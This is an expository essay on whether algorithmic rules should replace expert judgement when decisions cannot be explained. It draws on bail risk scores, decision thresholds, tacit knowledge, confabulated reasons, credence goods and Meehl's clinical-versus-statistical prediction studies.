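# Replacing expert judgement with algorithms when decisions cannot be explained

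## What is being decided, and what counts as an explanation

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge has to predict whether the defendant, if released, would come back to court and whether he would commit another crime. Suppose the defendant is a man of 23 on a burglary charge, with another case still open and a missed court date last year. The judge reads the charge and the record, watches him during the hearing, and sends him to jail. If his lawyer asks why, the judge can point to the missed date and the open case. She can't say how much each of them counted, or whether something in his manner influenced her decision, and she has released other men with similar records.

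Many courts also give the judge a risk score. Such tools assess over one million American defendants a year, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026). A statistical model trained on past cases may predict defendants' behaviour better than judges can, as *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) concluded from New York bail records. But such a model combines its inputs in so many ways that nobody can follow the whole calculation. So the judge who jailed the man can't fully explain why, and the alternative is a model that may predict better but is no easier to question. People disagree about how much he loses by not getting a full explanation, and about whether better predictions would make up for it.

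The same disagreement arises over doctors' diagnoses and loan officers' lending decisions. These people all use expert judgement, in which a trained person weighs a case and reaches a conclusion without a fixed written procedure. An algorithmic rule is a fixed procedure that turns recorded data about a case into a prediction or a decision. Either can be opaque, meaning that the people who need to know the grounds for a decision cannot know them.

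### The parts of a decision

To decide whether to jail a defendant before trial, a judge needs information, a prediction and a valuation of the possible errors. The information consists of the charge, the criminal record, in some places an interview about his job and housing, and whatever she notices in the courtroom. The prediction turns this information into a probability, such as a 40% chance that he will commit an offence if she releases him. The valuation is a judgement of how bad it would be to jail a harmless man or release a dangerous one. She then chooses an action, which can fall between jail and unconditional release. Under the United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), a federal judge can impose a curfew or put the defendant in the custody of a person who agrees to supervise him, and must choose the least restrictive conditions that will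 reasonably assure his return to court and the safety of others.

Economists draw the same line between predicting and valuing. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat artificial intelligence as an improvement in prediction, and reserve the word "judgment" for the process of working out the payoffs. (Their usage is narrower than "expert judgement", which covers the judge's predictions as well.)

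The split helps show what a disagreement is about. Two judges who disagree about the 23-year-old man may have different views of how likely he is to offend, and records of similar defendants are evidence about that. Or they may agree that the likelihood is 40% but disagree about how much risk the public should bear to keep a man out of jail. Records of past defendants can't settle that disagreement.

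The kind of decision also limits what a better prediction can show. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because the law ties the bail decision closely to a forecast. A sentence must also take account of retribution, deterrence and remorse, so even if a model forecast reoffending better than a judge does, that would not show that it produces better sentences.

### The threshold, and who sets it

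How high must the probability be before detention is the better choice? Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive the answer from the costs and benefits of each outcome. In the simplest version correct decisions cost nothing and bring no separate benefit. Let $p$ be the probability that the defendant offends if the judge releases him. Let $c_D$ be the cost of a wrongful detention, meaning the detention of someone who would have done nothing, and $c_M$ the cost of a missed offence. Detaining him has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_D$. Releasing him has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$. Detention is the cheaper choice when

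$$p > \frac{c_D}{c_D + c_M}.$$

If a wrongful detention is three times as bad as a missed offence, the threshold for detention is 3/(3+1) = 0.75. The man with a 40% risk is released, because jailing him has an expected harm of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and releasing him has an expected harm of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If a missed offence is instead three times as bad as a wrongful detention, the threshold drops to 0.25 and the same man is jailed.

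The assumption that "correct decisions cost nothing" overlooks the liberty a man loses when the judge detains him, even if he would have offended. Corbett-Davies and Goel also give a version that charges the cost of jail to every detention and credits the detention with the crime it prevents. The threshold is then the cost of a detention divided by the value of preventing a crime. If preventing the crime is worth twice what the detention costs, the judge should detain at 50% and above. If a detention costs three times as much as a crime, the threshold is 3, and since no probability can exceed 1, the judge should never detain anyone. Under the assumption that correct decisions cost nothing, the same ratio gives a threshold of 75%.

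*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) uses the second kind of accounting, with a constant $c$ for the cost of a detention in units of crime prevented. It restricts $c$ to values between 0 and 1, which assumes that a detention costs less than a crime. It also treats all violent crimes as equally costly and leaves out long-term effects. These simplifications are reasonable for a mathematical model, but each is a value judgement.

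An algorithmic rule can supply $p$, but it cannot find the 3 or the 1 in its data, because records of what defendants did do not show how much a month of a harmless man's liberty is worth. If a programmer writes those numbers into the software, it can issue the decision as well as the forecast, but the programmer, or whoever gave the instruction, has chosen the numbers. Sometimes nobody can write them down. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, locate human judgment in exactly those decisions, where people cannot describe the objective in code.

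American law gives little guidance on how much danger justifies detention. According to Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, constitutional doctrine allows detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty, but offers no method for weighing them. Federal judges need "clear and convincing evidence" for the facts behind a finding of danger, but this standard of proof does not specify how much danger is enough. Stevenson and Mayson argue that the ban on punishment before trial forbids courts to discount the harm to the detainee, which favours counting that harm in every detention. They also asked people to compare jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. A court could adopt those numbers, but it would still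 have to decide that survey answers are the right source and that a stranger's fear of jail should stand in for the defendant's.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) calls decision thresholds value-laden because they depend on how someone values the four possible outcomes (right and wrong detentions, right and wrong releases). This is true even when nobody mentions a threshold, since a tool that labels a person "high risk" uses a cut-off that somebody set.

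The cut-off also determines how good the prediction has to be. A flag that marks only people above the 0.75 threshold must be right at least three times in four. Pollanen calculates that if 3% of released defendants would go on to a violent rearrest, the tool must flag those people at 97 times the rate at which it flags everyone else. For a flag to be right half the time, the ratio must be about 32. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and applies equally to judges and models.

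### Three kinds of algorithmic rule

The oldest and plainest kind is the points score. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), describes one that American courts use, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses nine factors, such as age at arrest and earlier convictions. Four of them feed the score for missing court: an open charge, any earlier conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years and an older missed hearing. Each factor carries a fixed number of points, and the total converts to a scale from 1 to 6. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires every report to show the person's result on all nine factors along with the scores. The man of 23 can therefore see which entries in his record raised his score, and by how many points, but not why a given score should lead to a given restriction. Local officials make that value judgement in a separate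 table, the Release Conditions Matrix, which they have to draw up before they start to use the tool.

A machine-learned model works out its own formula from past cases. Kleinberg and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that builds a long series of small branching rules and adds up their results. Here one can read off what data went in, what probability came out and how well such probabilities matched the outcomes of cases outside the training data, but one cannot trace the route from one to the other in a form that a person can hold in mind. (Some learned models are short enough to read. This one isn't.)

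A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. A court could give it the case file, and it would return a recommendation with reasons in fluent sentences. But the model generates those reasons as more text, and they may not match what produced the recommendation.

### Explanation and justification

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) defines explaining something as communicating information that lets some audience reach a justified understanding of it, not just a feeling of understanding. What information is enough depends on who is asking and what they want to do. An engineer looking for a fault in the model needs different information from a defendant who wants to contest his detention.

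Lazar uses the word "explanation" for both the causes of an act and the reasons in its favour. Here, it means only an account of what led to a decision. A justification is an account of why the decision was right or permitted. Suppose the judge was really moved by the man's slouch, which she took for contempt, but the order she signs cites the missed court date and the open case. The federal provision quoted in *United States v. Cortez* requires a detention order of this kind, with written findings and written reasons. Her reasons may be good, and an appeal court may accept them, but they justify the order without explaining what led her to it.

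Conversely, an explanation of a model's output can be complete without justifying the decision. Suppose someone printed every branching rule and number in the learned model and traced the man's data through them to a probability of 0.8. The printout would fully explain the 0.8, though hardly anyone could use it. It would not justify detaining him, because it would contain nothing about why 0.8 is enough to jail a man.

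### Accuracy, accountability and legitimacy

People who object to an unexplained decision may be making any of three complaints, and answering one does not answer the others.

Accuracy concerns whether predictions come true. If a model gives each of a thousand defendants a 20% risk of offending, and about two hundred go on to offend, its probabilities are accurate for that group. Accountability is a relation between people in which the decision-maker must answer to someone who can question, judge and sanction them. A judge who has to defend a detention order before a higher court is accountable for it, even if her predictions are poor. Legitimacy is the rightful standing of a decision or of whoever makes it. If a court clerk used a model on his own initiative to lock up exactly the defendants who would have offended, his predictions would be perfect, but he would have no right to act on them,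 even if the whole town approved.

Lazar links the last two. He holds that power needs good aims, fair procedures and an authorised holder to be legitimate, and he counts accountability as part of fair procedure, so a decision-maker who answers to nobody falls short of legitimacy. Accountability isn't enough, though, since the clerk could have a strict supervisor and still have no authority to jail anyone.

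### The case for accuracy and the case for reasons

Those who put accuracy first start from the people whom errors hurt. Every wrong prediction either jails someone harmless or leaves someone to become a victim. If a model makes fewer of both errors than the judge does, keeping the judge means accepting extra jailings and extra crimes. The people who suffer them get nothing in return, not even an explanation, because the judge's written reasons may have little to do with what moved her. They argue that a tested record of being right protects people better than a plausible explanation, and that people already accept such a record from doctors whose diagnoses they cannot check. Some philosophers go further and derive the right to exercise power from competence alone, a position that Lazar reports and rejects.

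Those who hold that people are owed reasons start from the fact that detention is power over a person. Lazar asks the reader to imagine a state that uses its power for good ends but whose citizens cannot find out whether it is acting within its rights. Even with good results, he argues, such a state would lack legitimacy, because its citizens could not hold it to the limits they had set. His argument concerns what the powerful owe to the political community as a whole, but the defendant has a more immediate grievance. He may have missed his court date because he was in hospital, or because a clerk entered the wrong name. If nobody can tell him that the missed date counted against him, he does not know to correct the error, and the model's good average over thousands of other people does not correct it for him. On this view, the objection that judges are opaque too is weaker than it looks.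 A judge may not know what moved her, but the defendant has a lawyer, can testify and cross-examine witnesses, and can take her written reasons to a higher court, which will decide whether they justify her decision even if they were not what moved her.

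## Why experts cannot fully explain their judgements, and why they are believed anyway

Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot say how they keep their balance. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) used this example in *Tacit Knowing* to introduce tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot put fully into words. As he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell". He thought that much professional skill is tacit. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but she learns to recognise it in a patient by practising at the bedside.

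Polanyi traced the difficulty of explaining a judgement to how attention works. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the whole face and relies on the eyes, lips and chin without examining them. If they focus on the chin, they stop using it to recognise the face. British police once asked witnesses to build a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but the result could only serve as one clue among others.

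He also cited experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon came to expect the shock when one of those syllables appeared. But when asked which syllables these were, they named the wrong ones, so they had learned the pattern despite holding a false belief about what it was.

Some tacit knowledge can be put into words. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, which can help in training. But a pupil who has learned the movements one by one still has to discover how to combine them. Experts can therefore explain more of their skill in some fields than in others, and researchers have to find out how much by trying.

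### What experts recognise

In the early 1970s William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a board for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the position from memory. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were arranged at random. His advantage therefore came from seeing familiar groups of pieces where the beginner saw separate ones, not from a better memory in general. According to the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Chase and Simon estimated that strong players need about a decade of serious play to build up their collection of patterns, and that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 of them at sight, which is more than anyone could list on request.

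Klein found something similar among fire crew commanders. He and his colleagues expected a commander to compare two plans. Usually the commander thought of only one, based on his experience of earlier fires. He imagined carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed to work. If he saw a flaw, he changed the plan, and he turned to another only if he couldn't fix the first. If someone later asks this commander why he preferred his plan to the alternatives, he can't describe a comparison because he didn't make one.

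In a third case, researchers did get some of the knowledge into words. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter then questioned them in detail about particular incidents and drew out a list of signs, as Kahneman and Klein recount. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers used them to build a course for new nurses.

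Simon defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and this definition fits all of these people. The nurse recognises a sick baby much as she would notice that a friend looks tired, without being aware of the evidence behind her judgement.

### Interviewing specialists for their rules

The makers of expert systems ran into this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system was a program meant to reproduce a specialist's advice by applying a large set of if–then rules. To obtain the rules, a programmer interviewed the specialist, wrote down the answers, ran the program on test cases and returned to ask about the mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this work, described acquiring knowledge as the bottleneck of the field.

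Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck described a typical interview in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). The specialist agrees that the rule the programmer has drawn from his answers is true, but adds that anyone who has seen enough patients will know that it isn't quite true. Each exception leads to others, until the specialist's knowledge may end up as thousands of special cases.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a beginner follows explicit rules, but his perceptions move away from them as he gains experience. In his view, a specialist who has to state a rule falls back on the ones he learned as a student. The programmer therefore gets a beginner's rules, and the program performs like a beginner. If Dreyfus was right, more interviews with specialists would not have solved this problem.

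The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Mycin was a Stanford program built from specialists' rules. In a blind evaluation in 1979, infectious-disease experts rated its choice of drugs for meningitis at least as highly as the choices of Stanford's own doctors. Some of the nurses' difficulty in the newborn unit also seems to have come from the questions they were asked. They had no general rule to offer, but they could answer questions about a particular baby on a particular night. Critics of Dreyfus have pointed out that experts do some of their work by explicit reasoning, so the tacit part may be larger in some tasks than in others.

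### Reasons that people supply afterwards

An expert who doesn't know how she reached a judgement will usually still answer if asked. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which psychologists had influenced people by a known method and then asked them about it. In one, people with a fear of snakes heard a sound that experimenters passed off as their heartbeat. It sped up when they were warned of an electric shock, but not when they saw pictures of snakes. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but thought they were noise. Yet when the experimenters asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no change.

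In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when the experimenters asked why, the shoppers gave other reasons, none mentioned the position, and virtually all denied that it could have mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgements by asking what would plausibly lead someone to such a judgement, not by looking inward and observing the cause. Their explanation is correct when the real cause was noticeable and is something people expect to have an effect. A judge who is moved by a defendant's slouch may therefore honestly cite a missed court date instead, since that is an obvious reason to detain someone.

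Philosophers still dispute how much follows from the stocking experiment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who says the last pair felt softest may be right about how it felt and wrong only about what made it feel that way. But someone affected by a decision needs to know what caused it.

A later experiment found individual people giving reasons that could not have been their real ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 rounds, or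 13%. Including suspicions voiced later, they detected at most 26%. In the other rounds, people explained a choice they had not made, and some praised a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had switched found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the genuine ones.

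The effect occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas after shoppers had tasted or smelled them, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

The people in these experiments were not experts, and little depended on their choices. A doctor who diagnosed pneumonia would surely notice if the chart came back showing a broken leg. Some people in the photograph experiment also gave reasons that fitted their original choice rather than the picture in their hands, so an explanation can still partly reflect the real reason. The experiments therefore do not establish that experts' reasons are usually false. They do show that a person can give a confident and detailed account of a decision without that account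 being true, so confidence and detail are not enough reason to believe an expert's explanation.

### Inferring the rule from the decisions

A researcher who doubts an expert's account can try to work out the rule from what the expert does. This method is known as policy capturing. The researcher collects many of one expert's decisions along with the recorded facts of each case, and fits a model that predicts the decision. In the simplest version the model is a weighted sum,

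$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted judgement, each $x$ is a fact about the case, such as the number of missed court dates, and each $b$ is the weight that best reproduces the expert's past judgements. The model predicts what the expert will decide. It does not predict what the defendant or the patient will do.

Lewis Goldberg used this method in 1970 on 29 clinicians who had to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on eleven scales of a personality test. As Kahneman and Klein describe, he estimated from each clinician's judgements how much weight that clinician gave to each scale. (The resulting formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.)

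Researchers can then ask the expert how much weight she thinks she gives each fact, and compare her answers with the weights in the formula. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such comparisons in 1971 and found that people tend to overestimate how much they rely on minor factors and underestimate how much a few major ones determine their judgements. A judge might sincerely list eight considerations when three would reproduce nearly all her decisions. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty later qualified this result by finding that many people who could not state their weights accurately could still pick out their own formula from among other people's. That suggests they know more about how they make judgements than they can say, as Polanyi would have expected.

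Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas, and analysed the decisions of 21 magistrates. Each magistrate had to choose between a personal bond, which releases the defendant without payment in advance, and a secured bond, which requires it. The researchers fitted decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about things like age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five questions in a row matched at least 85% of their decisions.

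The 85% figure leaves out the roughly 18% of cases that none of the researchers' good trees could predict. A tree that matches 85% of the remaining 82% matches only about 70% of all the decisions. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the original cases, so a rule that always refused would have matched most of their decisions. The researchers answer this last problem well for a magistrate they call Judge 4, by also reporting the average of the tree's success rates on refusals and on grants. That average was about 93%, while a rule that always refused would have scored 50%.

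Manchanda and colleagues read the written reasons in 100 of the removed cases and could account for every one. In some, the clerk had ticked the wrong box, and in others the magistrate knew something that was not in the database. For example, one magistrate released a defendant who had missed his court date because he was in custody elsewhere. In two other cases the charge was the same class of family assault, but one attack had been much worse. This is evidence that magistrates' stated reasons can reflect what they did. It is weaker than it looks, because the magistrates wrote those reasons to support their own decisions, and forms from the cases that did fit may contain equally striking details.

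A short decision tree that matches a magistrate's decisions does not prove that she thinks that way. For Judge 1, the researchers found 1,188 trees that performed about equally well, and at most a few of them could resemble her reasoning. If two facts usually occur together, such as youth and a defiant manner, a model based on data that record age but not manner will attribute the effects of both to age.

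Still, the trees can reveal things that no magistrate would mention in an interview. Race ranked among the fifteen most important variables for 12 of the 21 magistrates. The trees for Judge 4 and Judge 9 produced opposite results in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. Those defendants would have reason to care which judge was sitting, but neither judge could have told them about the difference, because each sees only her own decisions.

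### When an unexplained judgement deserves trust

The nurses were right even though they could not say how they knew. An expert's judgement can therefore be good even when the expert can't explain it, so we need another way to tell a sound hunch from a worthless one.

Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career demonstrating errors of intuition, set out to map his disagreement with Klein, who had studied its successes. They found that they largely agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had adequate opportunity to learn them, including practice and feedback. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and a commander who has attended many fires has had a chance to learn them. Stock prices fail the first condition because if public information reliably showed which share would rise,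 traders would already have bought it and driven up the price.

Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands in between, so his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients himself.

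A bail judge gets feedback on one kind of error and almost no feedback on the other. If she releases a man and he commits a crime, she may hear of it, but if she jails a man who would have done nothing, nobody can show her the mistake. In 1992, James Shanteau sorted professions by the evidence on their performance. He listed court judges among those who do poorly, with stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, and listed livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots among those who do well. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists, because the same person can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud.

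The expert's confidence doesn't help to tell these cases apart. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could foresee how each would perform. Statistics from the officer school indicated his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People feel confident when their information forms a consistent story, which can happen even when they have very little of it. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

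This advice is hard for an outsider to apply. A patient would need to know how predictable her illness is and how often her doctor has learned the outcome of similar cases. Most patients know neither, but they follow their doctor's recommendations anyway.

### Relying on people one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe an expert without knowing the expert's reasons. Suppose a doctor has good reasons to believe that a patient needs an operation. The patient doesn't have those reasons and might not understand them, but she may have good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons. Hardwig held that this is enough for her to believe she needs the operation, and that insisting on working it out for herself would often be less rational. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig cited a physics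 paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have established its result alone.

Hardwig's argument still leaves the patient needing good reasons to think that her doctor is reliable, and if two doctors disagree she must choose between them. Alvin Goldman took up this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He called a statement "esoteric" if it belongs to a field of expertise and an outsider can't tell whether it is true. He then asked what other evidence an outsider could use to choose between experts, and found five kinds.

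She can listen to the experts argue. Even if she cannot check their premises, she can notice whether one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. This favours quick talkers, though, and the photograph experiment gives some reason to be wary of fluency. She can also look at what other experts think, and rely on people who assess expertise, such as the examiners who award degrees and certificates. She can look for interests and biases, such as a surgeon's fee. Finally, she can consult the expert's past record, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence.

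Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they don't reach their judgements independently. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance she needs an operation, and each doctor is right 80% of the time, whether or not she needs it. One doctor's "yes" raises the probability to 80%. A second "yes" from a doctor who examined her independently raises it to $0.8^2/(0.8^2+0.2^2)$, or about 94%. If the second doctor just read the first one's notes and agreed, it stays at 80%. If the doctors trained at the same school and so tend to make the same mistakes, the probability is somewhere between 80% and 94%.

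A record of past success can exist only if outsiders can eventually see who was right. Goldman's example is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. Almost nobody can check the prediction when she makes it, but anyone who looks at the sky on the day can. With many expert judgements, outsiders never get a chance to check.

### When the buyer never finds out

The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called services of this sort credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot judge their quality even after buying them. They gave the example of an appendix operation. A patient who recovers feels the same whether the surgeon removed a diseased appendix or a healthy one.

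The person who diagnoses a problem often also sells the remedy, so he can recommend too much, do too little, or charge for work he never did. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) analyses when he has a motive to do so. A mechanic who earns 50 dollars on a small repair and 200 on a large one gains 150 by selling the large one to a customer who needs the small one. If he earns the same on both, he gains nothing by lying, as long as the customer can at least see which repair he carried out. But earning the same on both prevents only dishonesty. An honest surgeon with poor judgement would still remove healthy appendixes, and his patients would still thank him.

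Professions have built several institutions that make up for what the client can't see. A licence shows that examiners once found the person competent, and it gives a board something to take away. It guarantees a minimum standard at entry and reveals little about the judgement he makes on a given day twenty years later. Liability gives him a reason to take care. In a malpractice case the court asks whether he met the standard of a competent practitioner, and it usually needs other doctors to tell it what that standard is. It works only when a patient discovers the harm. (It does not reach the bail judge at all, since American judges are immune from claims for damages over their rulings. Her decisions are open to appeal instead.)

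Peer review helps when a patient can't follow a surgeon's reasons. Another surgeon can follow them, notice when they are bad, and ask about the tacit part of the judgement in terms that only a colleague would understand. But he may share the errors of the profession, and he may not want to embarrass a friend.

Track records sometimes let outsiders measure the quality of a credence good. A patient can't tell whether the appendix her surgeon removed was diseased, but a pathologist can examine it under a microscope. By adding up the pathologist's reports, a hospital can learn how often each surgeon removes healthy appendixes, without the surgeon having to explain how he decides. But a surgeon who rarely removes a healthy appendix may have excellent judgement, or he may wait so long that some of his patients' appendixes burst. How many unnecessary operations are acceptable to prevent one burst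 appendix is a value judgement, like the choice of a threshold for detention.

### Numbers as a defence against distrust

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that professions adopt strict quantitative rules mainly because outsiders stop accepting their word and want something they can check. A profession with secure authority prefers to rely on its judgement. Mid-nineteenth-century British actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace a skilled actuary's discretion, and they largely got their way.

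The US Army Corps of Engineers was in a weaker position. *Transparency is Surveillance*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, retells Porter's account. For over a century the Corps chose its projects by weighing many considerations in words. Then Congress began to oversee it directly, and members accused it of favouring one district over another. The engineers could not disprove this by appealing to their experience, because the members could not tell experience from favouritism. So the Corps began to produce cost-benefit analyses, which anyone could audit but which gave little weight to anything the engineers could not express in money.

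Porter's thesis implies that an institution may choose a numerical rule over a judge's discretion for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A court suspected of bias can use a points score to show that it treated everyone alike, whether or not the score predicts well.

Nguyen argues that experts' real reasons are often unavailable to outsiders, either because they are tacit or because it takes training to assess them. If the public demands reasons it can assess, experts come under pressure to find some. In the mildest case, they decide as before and invent a reason to give the public. If overseers can check their claims independently, experts have to drop any option they cannot publicly justify, although they may still use their own judgement to choose among the rest. In the worst case, they adopt the public reason as their own goal. Something like this happened at American law schools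 when a magazine began to rank them. Administrators at first weighed the rankings against other aims, but the sociologists who studied them report that within a decade most seemed to have made the rankings their main goal.

He gives the National Endowment for the Arts as another example. When Congress suspected the agency of favouritism, it complained that the plays the agency had funded sold too few tickets. Ticket sales are easy to check, so a funder that relied on them would be easy to hold to account. But it would be bad at choosing original plays, because ticket sales have little to do with originality.

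Nguyen doesn't want to abolish oversight. He grants that it exposes corruption and bias, and thinks there is no painless way to balance it against trust. But his argument depends on the hidden reasons being good. Where Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold, as they do for the nurses, a rule that allowed only reasons a layperson could assess would lead to deaths. Where the conditions don't hold, the expert may have no special perception to protect, and making him "reason like a beginner" may do no harm. Nguyen's worst examples involve simple public measures, and he expects less damage when other experts do the assessing. A judge who must write out her reasons for a higher court is assessed by people who have done her job.

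### Whether authority is a substitute for explanation

In some of their work, experts rely on authority because they cannot explain their judgements. A nurse who says "this baby is ill" but can't yet say why is asking a doctor to take her word for it, and so far her only support is her experience.

But people also defer to experts who can explain everything. A mathematician can write out each step of a proof, and nearly everyone who accepts the theorem does so without reading it, because they lack the training to follow it or the time to try. Nguyen makes the same point about climate scientists, whose models and data may be completely explicit but still incomprehensible to most of the public. Even if every expert could state every reason, most people would still defer to them because checking those reasons would take too much time or training.

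Authority can also come from holding an office. A defendant goes to jail on a judge's order even if he, his lawyer and the guard all think she is a poor judge of character. Her right to decide does not depend on how well she can explain her decisions.

Experts also cannot count on their position to make people accept their judgements. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, point to safety officers in university laboratories who had the formal power to enforce the rules but still had to persuade researchers to comply. Their own fieldwork covered a German bank, a plant-breeding company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. In all three, managers had handed a decision to an AI system, and staff had to present its decisions to clients but could not easily overrule them. Staff who learned what a client needed and adapted their explanation to it kept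 their authority, while the others lost it. So explaining can be a source of authority, even for someone who did not make the decision. But the clients' acceptance does not show that the decisions were right, since a customer may accept the refusal of a loan that the bank should have granted. It also leaves open whether an algorithm deserves the deference that people give to experts.

Experts can also justify judgements that they cannot explain. Kahneman and Klein note that the best chess players see patterns that other grandmasters miss, but that the others can recognise that the idea is sound once someone leads them through it. Even if a player does not know why a move occurred to him, he can show what happens after each reply, and his opponent can look for a reply he has overlooked. Similarly, a doctor can tell a patient which findings support her diagnosis and which test result would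 prove it wrong, then order the test and change her mind if necessary.

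## Why statistical rules usually predict better than experts

Researchers can measure how often an expert is right without knowing her reasons, by recording her predictions and counting how many come true. They can do the same with a formula, so they can compare the two on the same cases.

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the question of whether experts or statistical rules predict better famous with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) restates the question and its conditions. There must be only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a parolee will commit another crime. The expert and the formula must have the same recorded data, and accuracy means average accuracy over many cases. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

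The comparison between experts and statistical rules is about how to combine facts, not how to collect them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) points out that a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn" can go into a formula like any other fact, though the nurse still has to notice it. Meehl wanted to know whether she should then use her own judgement to weigh it against the other facts or leave that step to a fixed rule.

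### The comparisons

A 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess may be the earliest comparison of statistical rules with expert judgement. Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He scored each man on 21 factors, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, giving one point for each factor that experts considered favourable. By Recht's account, only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did.

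Recht describes two prison psychiatrists who had made their own predictions. When they expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the points score. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the score. Grove and Meehl describe three psychiatrists, who were slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, the psychiatrists had an advantage because they left many men undecided, while the score had to cover everyone. But the score was still not very good at identifying violators. Its predictions of violation were right 51% of the time, which would not be enough to keep a man in prison if the threshold were 0.75.

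Other early studies gave the experts more information than the formula. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and school marks. The counsellors had both, plus further tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and interests, and an interview. They did about as well as the equation for women and significantly worse for men. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a 30-item scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, so these impressions predicted better when a fixed rule combined them than when the staff did.

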